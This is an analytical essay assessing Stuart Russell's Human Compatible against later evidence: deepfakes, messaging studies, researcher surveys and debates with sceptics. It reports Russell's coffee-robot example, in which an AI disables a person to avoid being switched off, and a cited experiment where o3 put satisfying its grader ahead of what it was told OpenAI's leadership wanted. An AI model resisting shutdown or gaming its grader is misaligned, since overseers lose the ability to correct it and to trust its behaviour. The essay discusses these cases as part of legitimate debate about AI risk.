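Alexander's worry assumes that the present harms would look silly in retrospect, and he was most wrong about deepfakes. He wrote that they had led to nothing worse than a few teenagers making pornography, and he couldn't see why a forged video should fool anyone more than a forged memo. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received an email about a secret transaction and suspected fraud. The employee was then convinced by a video call with deepfakes of the firm's finance chief and other colleagues, and transferred about $25 million. The pornography also mattered more than he allowed, and in May 2025 the United States made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. He was right about the wilder headlines, since no forged order from a president has started a nuclear war.

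He had a good mathematical point about algorithmic bias. If members of one group reoffend more often than members of another, a risk score that means the same thing for both groups will make errors at different rates in the two, unless it predicts perfectly. Critics who demand equality on every measure are asking for something no judge could deliver either. But in October 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues had reported a different kind of bias in an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted medical costs instead of illness, and because hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, it rated the Black patients as healthier. This fits Russell's pattern almost exactly and is a better example than most of those in the newspapers.

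Alexander asked whether algorithms are more biased than people in general. That remains unsettled, and it may be the wrong comparison. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let job applicants over 40 bring a collective age-discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applications for many employers. The ruling did not find any bias, but it draws attention to how biased software could screen out the same applicant at one employer after another, which a prejudiced manager can't do.

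Alexander's scepticism about the simple story that algorithms radicalise people has held up fairly well. He relied on correlational studies, which he admitted were weak, but researchers have since run experiments. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that giving Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election did not detectably change how polarised they were. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered the feeds of some 1,200 users of X for ten days. People who saw less hostile partisan material warmed to the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more of it cooled by about as much. The order of a feed can therefore shift people's feelings towards the other party slightly, but neither experiment tested Russell's bolder claim that algorithms learn to make people extreme because extreme people are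 predictable.

Alexander was right that the evidence in 2020 did not show automation destroying jobs. He added that, under most theories of why it hadn't, it might not do so in the near future either. That was a riskier claim, because those theories were based on experience with much less capable machines. In 2026, economists still disagreed about whether AI was reducing employment among young people.

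If anything, the deepfake panic has held up better than Alexander's dismissal of it. But the most accurate predictions don't always help Russell's argument. Although the Hong Kong fraud was serious, the software did what the criminals wanted, so it doesn't illustrate Russell's concern about machines pursuing objectives people didn't intend.

### Hooks

Alexander compared Russell's method with a dispute inside effective altruism, a movement that studies how to do the most good with one's money and career. The movement has popular "hooks", such as the claim that $3,000 spent on malaria nets can save a life, but these overlap only partly with what its leading thinkers spend much of their time on, including existential risk and how to promote plant-based meat. Alexander had no strong opinion about what the movement should do. He thought *Human Compatible* showed how well one can do at public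 relations while staying more accurate, page for page, than a *New York Times* article on the same subject.

The comparison is unfair to part of the book. Malaria nets provide no evidence about existential risk, and deepfakes provide little if any, but a feed that harms people by maximising clicks would provide some evidence about machines with fixed objectives.

Zack M. Davis, the first commenter under the Slate Star Codex review, told Alexander to listen to his "ick" reaction. Alexander had treated honesty as a way to stay trusted. Davis argued that it also matters because other people need accurate information. If writers report the evidence and arguments that actually convinced them, readers can combine these with everything else they know and decide for themselves. He used the $3,000 figure as an example. If it was wrong, the main problem would be that people were spending a lot of money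 because of a false number, not that it misrepresented what effective altruists think about.

Davis's reply is stronger than Alexander's original worry because a reader misled about deepfakes is worse off even if the writer's reputation never suffers. Davis's rule is also awkward for the misuse chapter. Russell had made up his mind by 2013, some years before deepfakes appeared, so they can't have been among his reasons. He may well have thought they deserved a chapter anyway, but a reader who comes to fear superintelligence because of them does so for a reason that wasn't Russell's.

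There is a good case for starting with today's harms, because every explanation has to begin with something the reader already understands, and a true, familiar example hurts no one. Someone who has never heard of an objective function may need the newsfeed example to understand the argument about superintelligence. A book limited to the reasons that convinced its author could also fail to persuade people who think differently.

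*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) went much further. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They suggested that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and have nothing in their own lives to compare with a machine takeover. They also found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of open letters about extinction, then rose in late August 2025 when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Alexander's review does not mention that kind of harm.

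Trippenbach and colleagues believe in the existential risk. They hope that worry about everyday harms will create "policy demand" for measures against AI risks generally, and they say in a footnote that people in AI safety were "all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". So they advise leading with arguments other than the ones that moved them, which is what Davis objected to. The approach may also fail to create that broader demand. A voter who fears for their job may demand a retraining scheme or a tax on automation, and neither would address a machine that resists correction. The test measured which subjects might get people to act, and people can act on their fears about jobs without forming any view about superintelligence.

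### Whether the two worries compete

Some critics have the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI does now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a possible catastrophe. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated what AI might do.

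The catastrophe headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms, which people considered more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, readers of the catastrophe headlines did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests distraction. But this difference narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment.

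These experiments are good evidence of how a few headlines affect one person in one sitting. They can't settle what happens to research funding or regulators' attention, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. That paper discusses them alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can hide harms that researchers have already documented. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction argument "largely unsupported", because attention to immediate concerns had not fallen and had in some cases grown. That finding is slightly weaker than it sounds, since attention to present harms could grow and still be less than it would have been otherwise.

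The experiments also bear on Russell's method, though Hoes and Gilardi did not set out to test it. People's answers about existential and immediate risks formed two separate clusters, which suggests that persuasion is harder than Alexander pictured. He imagined readers who already believe that AI is dangerous and need only a small push to believe the rest, but a person can be alarmed about biased algorithms and job losses and still treat superintelligence as a different subject. Russell's version might work better than a headline because he spends much of a book connecting the two.

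### Stating the extreme claim outright

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, took the opposite approach to Russell's in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wanted governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Alexander's joke about how little sceptics and believers differ no longer applied to them.

In his review of the book on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander recalled asking MIRI, while handing out grants the year before, why he should fund it ahead of groups with Harvard graduates or a celebrity spokesman like the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. MIRI answered "moral clarity". Alexander placed himself among those who see perhaps a 5, 15 or 30 per cent chance that AI will turn against humanity and look for the least bad gradual measures. MIRI, whose estimate he put at around 95 to 99 per cent, considered such measures as inadequate as a hard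 hat against an asteroid.

Alexander noticed that both camps said what they believed and that each, "coincidentally", also thought its own message was better public relations. The gradualists thought that moderation preserved good relations with universities, industry and government. MIRI thought that the public was sick of focus-group-tested language and might rise up if someone put the case plainly. Alexander recommended the book to general readers, as Clara Collier noted in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, though he was much less certain of its main premise. He disliked the middle part, a story about how a machine takes over.

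This is more consistent with his 2020 review than it might seem. In that review he was bothered by a claim about the present that the evidence could rule out, whereas the new book's title is a prediction that nobody can check yet.

Some respectable readers praised the book despite its title. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, collected endorsements in *No, Seriously, If Anyone Builds It, [Probably] Everyone Dies*. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, found the book "clearly written and compelling", and the security expert Bruce Schneier called it "sober". The endorsements come from the book's own website, so they are hardly a fair sample, and some are guarded. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, doubted that AI would lead to human extinction but conceded that this might be a failure of his imagination. ChatGPT had also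 come out since Russell's book, and by 2025 a warning about powerful AI needed less introduction.

Other reviewers were more critical. The Spectator's reviewer, in *The end is nigh*, was not convinced that the end was near and thought the book's proposals could start a nuclear war. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, considered the central thesis unproven. Shakeel Hashim agreed with the message but complained in Transformer that the book was "such a chore to read". Trippenbach and colleagues singled out the title as the sort of message that catches people's attention and then makes them defensive. They inferred this from psychology, and it fits the results of their own test, in which extinction did poorly.

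Yudkowsky and Soares do well by Davis's rule, though. Raymond Arnold argued in *The title is reasonable* that nobody could fairly accuse them of exaggerating, because years of consistent writing show that they believe their book's title literally. Mowshowitz agreed in *more reactions to if anyone builds it everyone dies* that people should say what they believe, and suspected that many attacks on the book came from critics' fear for their own respectability. Collier answered "Details matter" to those who would support anything that draws attention to AI risk. A confident claim can be sincere and still be wrong, and readers who trust Yudkowsky and Soares on extinction may also trust them on what governments should do about it.

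Supporters who disagreed with parts of the book had to decide how much of their disagreement to make public. One commenter on *this is a review of the reviews* had recommended it to acquaintances and would have promoted it on any larger platform, "leaving all nitpicking out of it". Mowshowitz, who thought the authors overconfident, expressed his reservation by adding the word "probably" to the title of his post.

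## Did AI researchers find it convincing?

Yoshua Bengio, who helped found deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, read *Human Compatible* before publication. By 2023 he was publicly warning about AI himself, and that year he described how he had changed his mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. Reading Russell had made him more aware of a possible existential risk, and he had understood the argument intellectually. But he still believed that AI research was on a good course and needed only some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

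He had thought that human-level AI was decades to centuries away. The systems in his lab were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them, and he expected future dangerous systems to work so differently that it would be difficult to design safety measures for them yet. He was glad that some people studied safety, and he carried on with his own research.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4 was then visibly better at the deliberate reasoning he had spent years trying to bring into deep learning, probably without any fundamental change in design. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and signed an open letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4.

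Bengio's earlier calm was consistent with *Human Compatible*, since a reader could accept the whole argument on Russell's timescale of about eighty years and go back to work. The book may still have prepared Bengio, because he already knew the argument when ChatGPT made it urgent. His essay ends by urging the field to discuss "what if we succeed?", which is nearly the heading Russell used in his 1995 textbook.

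In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune, in Goldman (2026), *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because of research at LawZero, the nonprofit he had launched the previous June. He wants to build a "Scientist AI" that makes honest predictions about the world and has no goals of its own. Bengio has come to share Russell's view of the danger, but his remedy is closer to the Oracle AI in Russell's book than to Russell's main proposal of uncertain objectives. He admits that few of the people most worried about catastrophe share his optimism.

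### Russell's argument in the surveys

The best measurement of what the field as a whole thought comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences. In each survey, it showed some respondents a passage by Russell and asked whether the argument "points at an important problem".

In the passage, Russell writes that the concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". The goal people give a machine may not match human values, and a sufficiently capable machine will protect itself and acquire resources to complete its task. He adds that if the objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often push the others to extremes. A delivery-planning program scored only on speed, for example, will burn any amount of fuel to save a minute. Russell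 ends by comparing this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

In 2017, well before he reviewed the book, Alexander described this passage on Slate Star Codex as basically the standard argument of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, "framed in a very normal-sounding and non-threatening way". It also had Russell's name on it. The question therefore comes close to testing what Alexander later admired in *Human Compatible*, but AI Impacts took the passage from something Russell wrote in 2014, so the answers aren't direct evidence about the book.

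AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) summarises the first results, reporting that two thirds of researchers thought the problem was at least moderately important. Alexander's post gives the full breakdown. The later figures are from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
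| Not real, or not important | 30% | 18% | 14% |
| Moderately important | 31% | 24% | 32% |
| Very important | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| More valuable to work on today than other problems | 8% | 27% | 31% |
| As valuable | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| Less valuable | 63% | 40% | 30% |
| People who took the survey | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 22% | 17% | 15% |

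Only some respondents to each survey saw the passage, and in 2023 about 1,320 answered the questions on it. The share who called the problem at least very important rose from 39% to 58%, then fell to 54%.

Most of that rise came before ChatGPT, since the 2022 survey closed in August of that year. *Human Compatible* appeared in the same interval, but so did much more capable language models, and many new people entered the field. The surveys don't show how much each of these contributed. AI Impacts also gave everyone the same passage, so the answers don't show whether Bostrom's stranger wording would have been less convincing.

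ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two famous open letters all came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, yet the share of researchers who put the problem among the most important in the field fell from 21% to 13%. More of them thought it was worth working on now, though, and the share who thought it less valuable than other work fell from 40% to 30%. Over the same period, the researchers' combined forecast for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. This looks a lot like Bengio's story, in which someone already accepts the argument and then changes their mind about how much time is left. The comparison is only suggestive, because AI Impacts invited authors from two publication venues in 2022 and from six in 2023. However, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that authors from the original two venues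 had very similar opinions to the full 2023 sample.

In 2017, Alexander was puzzled that 70% of experts accepted Russell's point but hardly any wanted to drop other work for it. He compared them to people who agree that the poor need necessities more than they themselves need luxuries, but who keep buying luxuries. He also offered a kinder explanation, that they saw little point in working on the problem yet. Later surveys support the kinder explanation, since the share of researchers who thought the problem at least as valuable to work on as others rose from 36% in 2016 to 70% by 2023.

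"As valuable as other problems" is a modest rating for something that might kill everyone. But the passage never mentions extinction, so a researcher could call the problem very important while thinking of a newsfeed that maximises clicks. Hanson's complaint that the book makes a small claim and a large demand applies here too.

### Whether the surveys can be trusted

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covered complaints about AI Impacts' ties to effective altruism and the small samples in its earlier surveys. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that the complaint about effective altruism was "probably hard to head off". She pointed out that she had written a well-regarded piece against the case for extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people assumed. As for the small samples, her team had worked to get more respondents in 2023.

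AI Impacts replied more fully in its *FAQ* in October 2025. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts offered participants $50, and 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few can have left in annoyance at the questions about extinction. Grace also found that participants who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate as everyone else, a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster.

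That last check is strong evidence against the charge that worried people were overrepresented in the sample. But it covers only the extinction question, and the answers about Russell's passage might not pass the same check. It also can't correct for the 85% who never replied.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, objected instead that asking researchers for probabilities of catastrophe treats them as forecasters and hides how varied and unsure their views are. Their own survey of 4,260 researchers, run in the summer of 2024, included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control, which is close to Russell's subject. Malicious use was the most common answer at 11%, followed by misuse at 10% and misinformation at 9%.

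O'Donovan and colleagues' survey had a lower response rate than AI Impacts'. They report 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. The answers they used came from about 4% of the people they invited.

The two surveys conflict less than the headlines about them suggest. Someone can consider Russell's problem very important and still worry more about criminals, and when no worry gets more than 11%, a share of 3% or 4% is less of a dismissal than it sounds. AI Impacts found a similar order in 2023, when it asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals were set wrongly came seventh.

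So most researchers, at least by 2023, did not share Alexander's embarrassment about deepfakes. Russell probably took less of a risk than it seemed in using them to address specialists. But the ranking also suggests that specialists, like the public in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, can be very worried about deepfakes without going on to worry about superintelligence.

Karanam sorted most of the 2024 answers herself. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, she also concluded from them that the language of existential risk had grown from a "niche, Silicon Valley ideology" into a more mainstream way of thinking about AI, even though few researchers put it first. If she is right, the effort to make the subject respectable succeeded more than the effort to make it a priority.

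AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon". Opinion may have changed a lot since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 what speed of progress would make them most optimistic, 35% chose something slower than the current speed and 38% something faster. The questions are too different to establish a trend, but the new survey shows much more concern.

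Some of the people who worry most have also become much less patient than Russell was in 2019. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

### What researchers like to read

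For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 authors from the main machine-learning conferences to rate eight introductory essays and talks on AI risk by how much they liked them, how far they agreed with them and how informative they found them. The researchers tended to prefer technical pieces by machine-learning researchers to philosophical ones.

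Russell's entry, the 2014 essay "Of Myths and Moonshine", came fifth. It contains the passage AI Impacts uses. Fifth is a middling result for a very distinguished author with a very normal tone. It only loosely fits Alexander's idea that an insider's name helps, because the insiders in the study also wrote more technically and more recently about the systems their readers were building. Eight texts and 28 readers are too few to tell these advantages apart.

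The ratings are also an imperfect measure of persuasion, because people can like a text without being persuaded by it. The favourite was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, on how AI systems can behave in new ways as they grow, which barely argues for existential risk. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which argues for it at length, came last. The ranking may partly reflect how little the audience had to accept in each piece, and the same may be true of the warm reception of *Human Compatible*.

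Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Russell's point that capable machines will protect themselves and acquire resources.

Some of those experts may have known the idea without the name, since Russell explains it without using the term. But Field also found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with such concepts, and he took this as a reason to teach the concepts better. It could equally be that people who are already worried read about the subject, in which case teaching the rest would change fewer minds than he hopes.

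### Those who stayed unconvinced

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, was familiar with the argument and disputed it with Russell in public. In the autumn of 2019, around the time *Human Compatible* came out, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in an article that machines would have no drive to dominate people unless someone built it in. Russell answered on Facebook with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. In his example, there is a 1% chance that a person will switch the robot off on the way, and the robot can disable that person first. It delivers the coffee 99% of the time if it leaves the person alone, and always if it disables them. The best plan for getting the coffee therefore includes disabling the person, even though the robot's program contains no drive to dominate.

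Bengio asked LeCun in the thread what he thought of this. LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to protect itself after delivering the coffee. He also thought only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, or leave themselves no way to add more when it misbehaved.

LeCun does not dispute the arithmetic, but he expects engineers to notice the problem and fix it as they fix other faults. That is a reasonable expectation for most technology, and it explains how someone can understand Russell and remain calm. The plan to add safeguards later is the weak point, because a machine with a fixed goal would have a reason to resist them.

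Melanie Mitchell and David Leslie objected to one of Russell's examples, an imaginary machine that is told to reverse the acidification of the oceans and uses up the oxygen in the atmosphere, suffocating everyone. In his *Nature* review, Leslie struggled to see any intelligence in this. Mitchell argued in her reply to Russell that general intelligence can't exist without common sense, values and social judgment, so a machine clever enough to re-engineer the oceans would also have the sense not to kill the people who gave it the task.

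A superintelligent AI probably would know better, in that it could predict people's horror. Russell's argument requires only that it doesn't care, and recent models give some reason to think that an AI can know what people want without caring about it. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, a late version of o3 usually put satisfying its grader ahead of what it had been told OpenAI's leadership wanted. Mitchell could fairly answer that o3 is a long way from general intelligence and that values might come with general intelligence, though nobody has shown that they would.

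The argument continued after ChatGPT's release. In June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark debated LeCun and Mitchell in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. Most of the audience sided with Bengio and Tegmark before and after the debate, but the vote moved slightly towards LeCun and Mitchell. Bengio and LeCun disagreed even though both had seen the same progress in language models and knew Russell's argument. Goldman wrote in January 2026 that LeCun does not think today's AI systems pose catastrophic risks to humanity. Russell could have said the same about the systems of 2019, because he was warning about later ones.
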